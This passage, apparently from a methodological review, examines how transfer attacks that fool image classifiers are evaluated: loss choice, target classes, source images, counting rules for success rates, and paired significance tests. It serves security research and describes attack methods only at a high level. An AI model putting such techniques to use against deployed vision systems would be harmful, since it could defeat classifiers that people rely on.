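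They tested three losses on the DEV set with its supplied targets and a limit of 16/255. The losses were cross-entropy, the usual choice; Po+Trip, a recent alternative designed to keep the gradient from fading as the attack proceeds; and their own logit loss, the negative of the target's logit. All three attacks included momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients. The first three columns of results are for ResNet-50 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as victim. The last two are averages over six victims, each attacked through several surrogates, some closely related to the victim.

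| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | Several surrogates, 20 steps | Several surrogates, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% | 51.6% | 87.7% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% | 56.8% | 84.4% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% | 57.8% | 88.1% |

With one surrogate, the three losses are within 3 points of one another after 20 steps, but the best and worst are 30 points apart after 300. With several surrogates, the ranking also changes with the number of steps. Po+Trip beats cross-entropy by 5.2 points after 20 steps but trails it by 3.3 after 100.

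More steps do not make every attack succeed. With momentum or blurring alone, the targeted success rate stayed poor however long the attack ran, while random resizing alone raised it substantially. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the cross-entropy attack never exceeded 0.7% on any victim at any number of steps.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a long attack is realistic because a real attacker has no reason to stop early and the attack takes little time. Their 300 steps took about three seconds per image, while the 2017 contest allowed five seconds on an older processor.

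### Why the logit loss keeps improving

Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of their loss to its gradient, which doesn't shrink as cross-entropy's does. But an attack that keeps only the sign of the gradient shouldn't care much about its size. An analysis by Weng and colleagues suggests that direction matters as well. A classifier's last layer computes the logit of class i from a feature vector φ and a weight vector Wᵢ. The gradients with respect to φ are

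cross-entropy: −Σᵢ pᵢ (W_t − Wᵢ)

logit loss: −W_t

where t is the target class and pᵢ the surrogate's probability for class i. Cross-entropy pushes the image away from whichever rival classes the surrogate still finds plausible. Once their probabilities are close to zero, the lead of the target's logit over the others stops growing. The logit loss ignores the rivals and keeps pushing towards the target. A victim that draws its boundaries elsewhere may need that larger lead before it gives the target label.

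Weng and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing all the logits by a constant T before applying softmax, which keeps the competing classes' probabilities from vanishing. In 300-step attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, setting T = 5 raised cross-entropy's targeted success rate from 42.7% to 77.8%, above the logit loss's 71.8%. For very large T, the formula for cross-entropy reduces to a multiple of −W_t, so the two losses should perform similarly. Consistent with this, cross-entropy reached 72.3% at T = 100.

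### Low-ranked targets after 300 steps

Zhao and colleagues then varied the rank of the target on the DEV images. Weng and colleagues, who repeated the test, name the models as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, so the results can be compared with those for the supplied targets, which are in the last column.

| Loss | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th | Supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
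| Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 82.6% | 77.6% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 49.1% | 38.2% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% | 72.5% |

The order again depends on the targets, with cross-entropy the best of the three on 2nd-ranked classes and the worst on all the others. Success rates fall less steeply than in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, and the logit attack still succeeds on more than half the images when the target is the least likely class. Longer attacks probably help most with distant targets, but the two experiments also differ in their images, attack methods and surrogates, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the extra steps.

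The last column gives some evidence of how the competition's organisers chose the supplied targets, which they did not explain. For all three losses, the success rate on supplied targets is within 1.5 points of the rate at the 500th rank, and a wrong class drawn at random has an average rank of 501. The results are therefore similar to what random targets would give, with no sign that the organisers favoured especially easy or hard classes.

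Weng and colleagues only partly reproduced the results of Zhao and colleagues. Their figures for the logit loss are all within two points of the originals. For cross-entropy, they report 7.0% on the least likely class, where Zhao and colleagues found 25.1%. They also report 23.7% at the 500th rank, which is hard to reconcile with their own 42.7% on the supplied targets. Their margin-based method, which scales the logits by the gap between the top two classes, shows a similar discrepancy, with 51.6% at the 500th rank and 76.5% on the supplied targets. Weng and colleagues conclude that this method works badly on low-ranked classes. That conclusion is doubtful, given these inconsistencies and a later measurement of 52.3% where they found 23.0%.

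Zhao and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose labels do not match ImageNet's classes. They counted an attack as successful if the target, or a class of similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the service's list of up to ten labels. On 100 images, the logit attack succeeded 18% of the time, Po+Trip 8% and cross-entropy 7%. These rates are far lower than most of those above, even though the usual test is stricter and requires the target to be the model's top answer.

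### How hard are the supplied targets?

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) measured the difficulty of the supplied targets more directly. Its method, BASES, computes an adversarial example on twenty equally weighted surrogates and sends it to the victim. If the attack fails, BASES adjusts the weights according to the victim's scores and tries again. This use of feedback means it is not a pure transfer attack, but it also makes the number of queries a measure of difficulty. The paper tested three kinds of target on 100 images, with DenseNet-121 as the victim.

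| Target | Average confidence before the attack | Success | Average queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (2nd-ranked) | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
| Supplied | 0.0000089 | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
| Hardest (least likely) | 0.000000017 | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

The average confidence in the top class was about 0.8. With these averages, the formula for logit gaps gives an attacker a gap of about 2.3 to close for the easiest class, 11.4 for the supplied target and 17.6 for the hardest. The average of the individual gaps would be somewhat different. The model initially assigned almost no probability to the supplied targets, so they are a serious test, though the hardest classes would be a harder one.

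The success rates differ little because the attack is so strong. With the easiest targets, 98 of the 100 images succeeded at the first query, before the attack had used any of the victim's answers. The twenty surrogates also included two other DenseNets. When an attack succeeds on nearly every image, differences in difficulty between targets show up only in the query count.

### Random and least likely targets side by side

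Recent papers have begun to report results for more than one rule for choosing targets. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran six attacks on the DEV set with "random" targets and again with the least likely class. The random targets are probably the supplied ones, since the logit attack scores 70.0% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, close to the 72.5% that Zhao and colleagues found with more steps. The table gives averages over four victims, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 200 steps. Margin is the method by Weng and colleagues, SupHigh also suppresses other high-confidence labels, SU is the cropping method by Wei and colleagues, and CFM mixes in features from other images.

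| Attack | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1% | 11.3% |
| Logit | 38.6% | 25.8% |
| Margin | 39.9% | 26.5% |
| SupHigh | 40.9% | 26.8% |
| SU | 42.2% | 29.2% |
| CFM | 60.9% | 47.9% |

Every attack loses between ten and fourteen points, but the order stays the same, which makes reversals less of a concern. In the experiments by Gao and by Zhao, the order changed between very easy targets and the rest, but not between ordinary targets and the hardest ones. The supplied targets may therefore rank attacks about as well as the least likely classes do, at least with this surrogate.

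The surrogate can matter, though. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, all six attacks did slightly better on the least likely classes than on random ones. The logit attack, for instance, averaged 3.0% against 2.1%. Zeng and colleagues do not discuss this difference. The rates are so low that small quirks could produce it. For example, the same few classes might be the least likely for many images, and some of those might be easy to reach from Inception-v3.

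The paper tests an addition to existing attacks. At each step, the program cuts the image into sixteen blocks, picks nine at random, pads each to full size and attacks all nine together with the whole image. This is meant to put features of the target class throughout the image, in case the victim model relies on a different part of it from the surrogate. Zeng and colleagues call the benefit "even more remarkable" for the hardest targets. For the logit attack, the relative gain rises from 28.8% on ordinary targets to 39.9% on the hardest, but the gain in percentage points falls slightly, from 11.1 to 10.3. The same gain in points is a larger relative gain when the starting rate is lower, so relative improvements on hard and ordinary targets can't be compared unless the paper also gives the success rates.

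*Two Heads Are Better Than One*, from largely the same team, also reports a greater improvement from fine-tuning on the least likely classes than on random ones.

### Attacks trained for a few fixed classes

The attacks so far start from scratch on every image. A generator, such as the contest entry by Preferred Networks, is trained once and then needs only one pass for each new image. For targeted attacks, researchers commonly train one generator per target class. Naseer, Khan and colleagues train their generators, known as TTP, in these steps (*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, 2021).

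1. Take a batch of ordinary photographs and make a second copy of each, for instance by rotating, cropping or recolouring it.
2. Let the generator alter both copies, and clip the results to the perturbation limit.
3. Run the altered images and real photographs of the target class through a fixed, pretrained network.
4. Adjust the generator so that the network's outputs for the two groups have similar distributions.

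The generator thus learns the general features the network associates with the target class, rather than how to move a single photograph across one boundary. Naseer and colleagues used 50,000 training photographs and 1,300 photographs of the target class, and went through the data twenty times. They then pushed every ImageNet validation image outside the target class towards that class, and averaged the success rates over ten target classes, or a hundred in one experiment.

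The argument for such a short list is that it saves computation. Training one generator means processing 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 photographs, plus their altered copies, while the logit attack on the whole DEV set computes 300 × 1,000 = 300,000 gradients. These steps don't take equal amounts of computation, but training a generator for a single class already takes about as much as attacking the entire set, or more, and the DEV set has targets from all over ImageNet. Zeng and colleagues calculate that using TTP for random or least likely targets with their four surrogates would take 4 × 1,000 generators, which they call prohibitive.

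A fixed list of target classes also suits an attacker who wants thousands of different images to receive one particular label, because the attacker can train once for that label and then make each adversarial example with little computation. Every target class is also tested on every image, which gives a reliable success rate for each class. The supplied targets can't provide this because each class is the target of only a few images.

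Later researchers have tried to reduce the training required by using a single generator, such as C-GSP, that takes the desired class as an input. Such a network has limited capacity, so the number of classes it serves also affects its score. When Zeng and colleagues trained a C-GSP generator for ten classes, its success rate averaged 47.3% over four victim models, compared with 59.8% for ten separate TTP generators.

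### Why ten classes can't stand in for a thousand

Using many images does not make up for using few target classes. Suppose that success rates vary across target classes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a hypothetical but plausible figure. The average over ten randomly chosen classes then has a standard error of 15/√10 ≈ 4.7 points, no matter how many images are used per class. With a hundred classes, the standard error is 1.5 points. Two papers that each chose ten classes at random could easily report success rates six or seven points apart for the same attack.

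The choice of target classes matters when a paper compares a new average with a published one. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports success rates of 74.65% for "hen" and 76.75% for "soccer ball", and an average of 66.57% over ten randomly sampled classes. At least one of the ten must have had a rate at least eight points lower than either example. The paper compares its average with the 52.0% that GAP's inventors reported for their earlier generator. A difference of more than fourteen points is probably too large to be due to the classes alone, but the size of the improvement is uncertain unless both teams used the same ten.

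Zeng and colleagues' results show the error a mismatch can cause. They ran their improved attacks on the DEV images twice, once with the varied targets and once with the ten classes for which Naseer and colleagues had released generators. All the attacks below used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the rates are averages over four victims.

| Attack | Varied targets | Ten fixed classes |
|---|---|---|
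| Logit, with blocks | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| SupHigh, with blocks | 54.0% | 57.9% |
| CFM, with blocks | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| TTP | – | 59.8% |

All six of their attacks had success rates three to six points higher on the ten classes than on varied targets. On the ten classes, TTP's 59.8% is 5.9 points above the logit attack and 1.9 points above SupHigh. Comparing TTP's rate with the other two attacks' rates on varied targets, such as the logit attack's 49.7%, would inflate those leads to 10.1 and 5.8 points.

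The distortion was greater in one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, which used VGG-16 as the victim. Their logit attack scored 62.7% on the supplied targets and 72.5% on the ten classes, while TTP scored 78.6% on the ten classes. Comparing TTP's score with the logit attack's score on the supplied targets gives TTP a 15.9-point lead, but 9.8 of those points come from the difference in targets.

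An accidental comparison suggests that a success rate averaged over a large list of target classes depends less on which classes are chosen. Zhao and colleagues used the logit loss to make one perturbation per class that works on many images, and averaged its success over all 1,000 classes. Zeng and colleagues repeated this for classes 0 to 99, which are all animals in ImageNet's numbering. The averages are close despite this lopsided selection: 65.9% and 64.9% with VGG-16, 22.8% and 20.7% with ResNet-50, and 21.8% and 17.5% with DenseNet-121. Other settings may explain part of the differences.

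### What a matched comparison needs

The practical way to compare the two kinds of attack is to run the image-by-image attack on the generator's classes, since training a generator for every supplied target would take far more computation. Both attacks should use the same surrogates, victims, perturbation limit and starting images, excluding images that already belong to the target class. The image-by-image attack also needs enough steps to converge. Naseer and colleagues report a large advantage for TTP over image-by-image attacks, but they ran those attacks with default settings. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the advantage disappears when the image-by-image attacks use the logit loss and 300 steps.

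Even a matched comparison may hold only at the limit used. Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks on the ten classes at two limits.

| Limit and attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255, TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16/255, logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8/255, TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
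| 8/255, logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

With one surrogate, TTP is ahead at 16/255 but behind at 8/255, though only barely on VGG-16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP depends on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, which requires larger perturbations. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports the same reversal on the ten classes with a different attack. Its fine-tuned SupHigh averaged 60.9% against TTP's 64.9% at the larger limit, and 33.0% against 29.5% at the smaller. C-GSP fell from 51.5% at the larger limit to 6.3% at the smaller.

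Finally, a paper should name its target classes, because nobody can repeat a test described only as using "ten targets". Cai and colleagues name theirs when they compare BASES with TREMBA, an attack that needs a generator for each class. They tested TREMBA on the six classes that had trained generators, numbers 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which are a fish, three birds and two reptiles. The main results for BASES use the supplied targets, which range over all of ImageNet. On DenseNet-121, TREMBA needed an average of 70 queries and BASES needed 1.8, a difference too large for the choice of targets to explain. If the difference had been smaller, the list of classes would have given readers reason to suspect that the targets caused it.

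## How much does a success rate depend on the source images and how they are counted?

If two researchers run the same attack on the same models, each with 1,000 ImageNet photographs drawn at random, their success rates will usually fall within about four percentage points of each other. The gap can be far larger if they choose their photographs differently, and even identical results give different rates under different counting rules.

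### Ten thousand draws of 1,000 images

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) measured how the choice of source images affects an attack's success rate. The researchers used the 19,025 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that seven models all classified correctly. The models were AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-B and ViT-L. Each served as the surrogate for attacks on the other six, giving 42 pairs. The attacks were MI-FGSM, PGD (a close relative of I-FGSM) and CW, which looks for the smallest change that works. All three aimed at a random wrong class, but the researchers counted any misclassification by the victim model as a success.

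The attacks had more help than a transfer attack normally gets. The perturbation limit was 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255. The researchers also checked the victim models' predictions after every step, kept any version of the image that worked, and tried up to five classes when an attack failed. With fifty steps per class, a PGD attack could have 250 chances per image. The success rates are therefore not comparable with those of an attack that submits one finished image, but they can still show how much success depends on the source images.

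The researchers then drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, noted the success rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They report differences of up to 12.5 points between the lowest and highest rates, though some gaps in their tables are slightly larger. The last column below gives the calculated gap that chance alone would produce.

| Surrogate → victim | Attack | Lowest | Average | Highest | Gap (points) | Gap expected from chance |
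|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → ViT-B | PGD | 61.7% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | CW | 20.6% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 12.8 | 10.5 |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | MI-FGSM | 80.1% | 84.6% | 89.2% | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | PGD | 41.2% | 47.8% | 54.8% | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | PGD | 21.3% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 12.7 | 10.6 |

For a given attack and pair of models, each image has either transferred or not, so a draw is like taking 1,000 balls from an urn of two colours. If a share p of all the images transfer, the success rate on n random images has a standard error of about

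√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% success on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 3.1 points either side. The highest and lowest success rates in 10,000 draws are on average about 7.7 standard errors apart. The last column is calculated from that figure, with a small correction because the pool is finite. The reported gaps are up to about two points wider than the calculated ones, and the described procedure does not explain the difference. Still, most of the 12.5-point gap comes from comparing the two most extreme of 10,000 draws.

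Comparing two papers amounts to comparing two draws of source images. For PGD on the two transformers, the difference in success rate between two draws has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so 95% of such pairs would differ by no more than 4 points, and a 12-point gap would almost never occur. Still, many new attacks beat the best earlier one by less than 4 points.

At 50% success, an interval of one point either side requires about 9,600 images. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) averaged their success rates over four random sets of 10,000 ImageNet images and found a standard deviation below one point for every measurement. The formula predicts a standard deviation of at most half a point for sets of that size.

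The formula is less reliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 images, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the attack could still fail on another image. Wilson's interval, a common alternative, puts the true rate above 99.6% in that case. *ARMOR++* (2026), a paper on attacking deepfake detectors, uses this interval for its success rates.

### Fragile images

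Ozbulak and colleagues also altered the photographs without attacking any model. They added two kinds of random noise and shifted all the pixel values up or down together, never by more than 38 levels. The researchers call 9,615 of the 19,025 images fragile because at least one of seven models changed its prediction. This test is generous, since each image went through many variations and a single changed prediction was enough. But the result exposes a weakness of untargeted success rates. If plain noise can change a photograph's label, an attack that also changes it may not be very strong.

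Fragile images transferred much more often than the rest. To find such images without running every attack, the researchers tried several measures of a model's uncertainty about the unaltered photograph. The one they chose for filtering is a ratio,

Q = (second-highest probability) / (highest probability)

A Q near 1 means two classes are almost tied. The next table gives average PGD success rates for the 10% of images with the lowest Q, all images, and the 10% with the highest Q.

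| Surrogate → victim | Lowest tenth of Q | All images | Highest tenth of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 5.4% | 27.7% | 73.2% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 5.4% | 33.6% | 75.4% |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |

These differences are far larger than those between random draws. Seven models classify all of these images correctly, yet the ResNet-50 attack appears very weak on one tenth of them and very strong on another. Choosing photographs that models classify with high confidence, or dropping unclear ones, therefore changes the difficulty of a test, even if the choice is made without looking at any attack's results.

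Q only roughly predicts how often a single image transfers. Its correlation with the number of model pairs on which the image transfers was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for CW and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. A simpler measure, one minus the highest probability, predicted this about as well.

Ozbulak and colleagues propose removing the images at both ends of the Q scale and sampling from the middle. They report that this cut the largest gap between draws from 12.5 points to 7.6. The 7.6 figure matches their results for PGD examples made on ViT-L and tested on AlexNet, with the top and bottom quarters of images removed. For the two transformers, the same filter cut the PGD gap only from 12.3 points to 10.1.

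The filter probably does little to narrow the spread between random draws, because that spread depends on the overall success rate and the number of images, not on whether the successes come from fragile or sturdy images. Removing the most fragile and the sturdiest images narrows the spread substantially only if it also pushes the success rate towards 0% or 100%. This happened with CW examples made on ViT-L and tested on AlexNet, where the gap fell from 12.1 points to 2.8 while the average rate fell from 12.5% to 4.0%. The filter is more useful for making two sets of photographs similar in difficulty, or for checking whether they are.

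### What a fixed set does and does not cure

When everyone uses the DEV set, nobody gets easier images by chance, which is one reason published results for the same attack can agree so closely.

But a set of images that every paper shares may still be unusual. Suppose a benchmark took 20% of its images from the highest tenth of Q, instead of 10%, and the rest in the usual proportions. The PGD rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 would rise from 27.7% to about 33%. Every paper using the benchmark would report the higher rate, which would look well established because the papers agreed.

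The DEV set, by contrast, may understate transfer rates. Its labelling procedure probably favoured easy photographs, and confident predictions are associated with low transfer rates. Researchers could easily check this by running a few standard models on the unaltered images and comparing the distribution of Q with that of the ImageNet validation set.

A success rate on the DEV set is exact for those 1,000 images, but readers usually want to know how well an attack would work on similar photographs. A 95% interval gives a reasonable minimum for the uncertainty about that. Any bias in the selection must be added, because the formula assumes a random sample from some larger collection, and the competition's organisers did not draw their photographs that way.

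### Which examples count?

An attack's success rate depends on which images are counted in the numerator and denominator. Researchers use five counting rules, which can give five different rates for the same attack run.

The simplest way to calculate a success rate is to count every image and compare the victim model's answer with the true label. Wang et al. and Liang et al. define it this way, and their definitions do not exclude images that the model misclassified before the attack.

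Other researchers count only images that were classified correctly before the attack. Inkawhich and colleagues require both the surrogate and the victim to have classified the image correctly. Gao and colleagues chose images that all four of their networks classified correctly, because they consider it pointless to attack an image that is already misclassified. Ozbulak and colleagues did much the same with seven models. Requiring every model to be correct means that all the victims are tested on the same images, but each extra model shrinks the set and removes more of the difficult photographs. In the study with seven models, only 38% of the validation set remained.

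A third rule takes only the examples that fooled the surrogate and calculates the share that also fool the victim. A fourth, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), counts the examples that both models get wrong and divides by the total number of images.

The last rule ignores the true label and counts any change in the victim's prediction. Nakka and Alahi (2025) use it in *NAT*, a paper on attacks that disrupt single units of a network, and call the result the "fooling rate". Zhang and colleagues use the same term for the share of all their adversarial examples that deceive the victim, so the definition may differ between papers.

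In an invented example, a victim model classifies 950 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. After the attack, it is wrong on 500 of those 950. Of the 50 it originally misclassified, it now gets 5 right by accident, gives 15 a new wrong label and gives 30 the same wrong label as before. The attack fooled its surrogate on 900 images, and the victim is wrong on 530 of these.

| What counts as a success | Out of | Calculation | Rate |
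|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | All images | (500 + 45) / 1,000 | 54.5% |
| Wrong label | Images the victim first got right | 500 / 950 | 52.6% |
| Wrong label | Examples that fooled the surrogate | 530 / 900 | 58.9% |
| Wrong label from both models | All images | 530 / 1,000 | 53.0% |
| Any change of label | All images | (500 + 15 + 5) / 1,000 | 52.0% |

The same set of predictions gives success rates from 52.0% to 58.9%, depending on the counting rule. Under the last rule, the five images whose wrong predictions the attack corrected also count as successes.

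The first two rules are related by a simple formula. If the victim's accuracy on unaltered images is a, the attack fools it on a share c of the images it had right, and a share r of the images it had wrong stay wrong, then

rate on all images = a·c + (1 − a)·r

In the example, the rate on all images is 0.95 × 0.526 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.545. The two rates differ by (1 − a)(r − c), so the choice between them matters most when the victim is inaccurate and the attack is weak. If the attack had fooled this victim on only 5% of the images it had classified correctly, the rate on all images would have been 9.3%, nearly twice as high.

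One adversarially trained model in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues probably has this problem. Its error rate is 39.7% under I-FGSM, 40.0% under FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM, although the success rates of these attacks differ widely on other models. Adversarially trained models often lose accuracy on ordinary photographs, so many of the errors may have been there before the attack. If the model misclassified 38% of the unaltered images, and all of these stayed wrong, I-FGSM would have fooled it on only 2.7% of the images it originally classified correctly. GRA, a stronger attack in the same table, has a published rate of 49.7%, and would have fooled it on 18.9% of those images. The ratio between the two attacks' rates would rise from 1.25 to seven. The 38% is hypothetical, but anyone with the model could measure the true figure in minutes, and tables of success rates should include it.

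### When the counting rule changes the winner

Attacks on one victim usually rank in the same order under the first two rules, because every attack is scored on the same images. Under the third rule, each attack has its own denominator, so the order can change.

Gao and colleagues report two measures. The targeted success rate, tSuc, is the share of all adversarial examples that the victim classifies as the target class. The targeted transfer rate, tTR, is the share of examples successful on the surrogate that also succeed on the victim. NI-FGSM is a variant of MI-FGSM that computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current image. Gao and colleagues compared it with their own attack combined with the same technique, using DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the victim, and targets that the model ranked tenth.

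| Attack | tSuc | tTR |
|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM | 21.96% | 22.05% |
| PAA with the NI-FGSM technique | 20.98% | 25.84% |

NI-FGSM scores one point higher than PAA on tSuc but almost four points lower on tTR, which leaves out images on which an attack failed to fool its surrogate. Dividing tSuc by tTR shows that NI-FGSM fooled its surrogate on at most 99.6% of the images and PAA on at most 81.2%. PAA's tTR therefore leaves out at least 18.8% of the images.

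Which rate is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone who must get one particular photograph past the victim cares about tSuc. tTR is the better guide if any of a thousand photographs will do, because the attacker can test them on the surrogate, discard the failures and submit the rest. For comparing attacks, tSuc is the safer main figure, because an attack can raise its tTR by failing on all but the easiest images.

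The definition of success can matter as much as the denominator. Inkawhich and colleagues tested two versions of a targeted attack that works on the surrogate's hidden layers. FDA+ms also pushes the image away from its original class, while FDA+fd pushes the image's features away from their original values. On images transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-19, FDA+ms caused more errors of any kind (91.9% versus 81.2%), but FDA+fd produced the target class more often (29.0% versus 21.7%).

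The success rate also depends on how many tries the attack gets per image. Nakka and Alahi train forty generators, each of which alters the image differently, and count an attack as successful if any of the first k results changes the victim model's answer. On sixteen convolutional networks, the average rate rises from 84.0% with one try to 93.9% with ten and 96.2% with forty. On seven transformers, it rises from 25.0% to 44.9% and 53.5%. They state the number of tries clearly and use the single-try rates to compare with other attacks. The forty-try rates are not comparable with single-try rates from other papers.

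### Two attacks on the same images

Most readers of a benchmark table want to know whether one attack is better than another. Comparing the two attacks image by image is a better way to tell than checking whether the 95% intervals for their success rates overlap, because the intervals don't show which images each attack succeeded on.

Take again the invented case in which attack A fools the victim on 700 of 1,000 images and attack B on 680. If the two had used separate random samples, the difference of 2.0 points would have a standard error of 2.1, and nobody could say which was better. But suppose the results on shared images look like this:

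| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| A fails | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

The attacks have the same result on 940 images, which reveal nothing about which is better. The evidence lies in the 60 on which they differ. If the attacks were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test asks how often 60 tosses would split as unevenly as 40 to 20. With b for the images on which only A succeeds and c for those on which only B does, an approximate version is

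z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √60 ≈ 2.6

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact coin-toss calculation gives a probability of about 1.4%. The difference of 2.0 points now has a standard error of only 0.8 points and a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

The same totals could also arise if A alone succeeded on 120 images and B alone on 100. Then z would be 20/√220 ≈ 1.3, and the lead could easily be luck.

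Pairing helps because some photographs are easy for almost any attack and others are hard for all of them, as the results for high and low Q suggest. This shared difficulty adds noise to each success rate, but subtracting one rate from the other cancels it. If success with A were independent of success with B, the two would differ on about 428 images, and the paired test could detect no smaller a gap than the ordinary test. The paired test can detect smaller gaps when the two differ on fewer images.

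Liang and colleagues' attack, PIA, randomly changes the perspective of an image before each gradient calculation, while a rival attack, SID, resizes images at several scales. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PIA's success rate averages 82.9% over eight models and SID's averages 82.2%. Against ViT, PIA succeeds on 600 images and SID on 581. This lead of 19 is significant at the 5% level only if there are at most 94 images on which just one of the two attacks succeeds (19² / 1.96² ≈ 94). The table does not give that number, which can only be counted from image-by-image data.

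With MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate, PIA's success rate is 80.7% and SID's is 80.6%. Adding up the columns for the eight models gives PIA four more successes in 8,000 predictions, and it is behind on four of the models. Liang and colleagues conclude that PIA beats all the existing methods with every surrogate, but for this surrogate it would be fairer to say that PIA is about as good as SID. The 8,000 predictions are also not independent, because they come from the same 1,000 photographs, and an image that fools one model is likely to fool another.

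McNemar's test accounts only for chance in which images were selected. Attacks that make random choices, such as PIA, can also give different results each time they run. *ARMOR++* therefore runs every method with three random seeds and takes the majority result for each image, so that each image counts as one independent trial rather than three. It reports the variation between seeds separately.

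A paper that compares its attack with many others is also more likely to record a win by chance. *ARMOR++* makes twelve comparisons and applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of the twelve p-values to be at most 5%/12, or about 0.4%. The hypothetical lead of A over B, with a p-value of 1.4%, would not pass if it were the strongest of twelve results.

### How often do papers report uncertainty?

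Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on transfer attacks report intervals or repeated runs. The main tables by Wang, Liang and Zhang and their colleagues give single figures with neither, and surveys of related fields suggest this is normal.

The closest review is *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), which covers 231 studies that use generative networks to detect or resist attacks on computer systems. Only 24 (10.4%) included a statistical test, 16 (6.9%) explicitly reported repeated runs, nine (3.9%) gave confidence intervals, and two stated their random seeds.

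Machine-learning papers often omitted confidence intervals and hypothesis tests around the time of the competition. According to *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018), 174 of the 194 papers at ICLR 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, had a section on experiments, but only 11 mentioned terms related to hypothesis testing and 11 contained the words "confidence interval". These word counts are a crude measure, since a paper can mention an interval without reporting one. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a review of papers that propose new algorithms, found intervals in 32% but a formal test against a suitable baseline in only 3%. None of the papers with intervals explained how they were calculated or cited a source for the calculation.

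When they submit a paper, some authors must now say whether they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. *Frame the adversary* (2026), a paper on a new attack, reproduces a checklist that includes this question. Under the checklist, authors should also state which source of variation the error bars capture. For a transfer attack, that could be the choice of images, the attack's random choices or the choice of models.

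*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tests all 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs of sixty detectors. It estimates the uncertainty due to the choice of detectors with a jackknife, which recalculates a result leaving out one detector at a time. Treating the pairs as independent would make the intervals too narrow, since each detector appears in 118 of them.

Researchers who use the DEV set could make paired tests possible with almost no extra work by publishing the victim models' predictions. For one attack and eight victim models, the file would contain 8,000 labels.

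## How much does a ranking of attacks depend on the victim models and settings?

Two attacks can switch rank when a researcher tests them on transformers instead of convolutional networks. Settings that look like technical details, such as the number of gradients per step, can also change the ranking. The most complete evidence on the DEV set comes from TransferAttack, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built for their 2026 review.

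The evaluation covered more than a hundred attacks, with ε = 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. Most used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and were tested on twelve other models. Three were convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four were transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five were defences: an adversarially trained network, the denoiser that won in 2017, randomised smoothing (a vote over many noisy copies of an image), and NRP and DiffPure, which try to clean the image first.

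### The victims can pick the winner

VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM extend MI-FGSM, the momentum attack from the 2017 contest. VMI-FGSM steadies each step by averaging the gradient over random points near the current image. EMI-FGSM averages it over several points along the direction of the previous step. The table gives average success rates, calculated from the benchmark's columns, excluding the surrogate's.

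| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| TIM | 47.9% | 18.5% | 37.7% |
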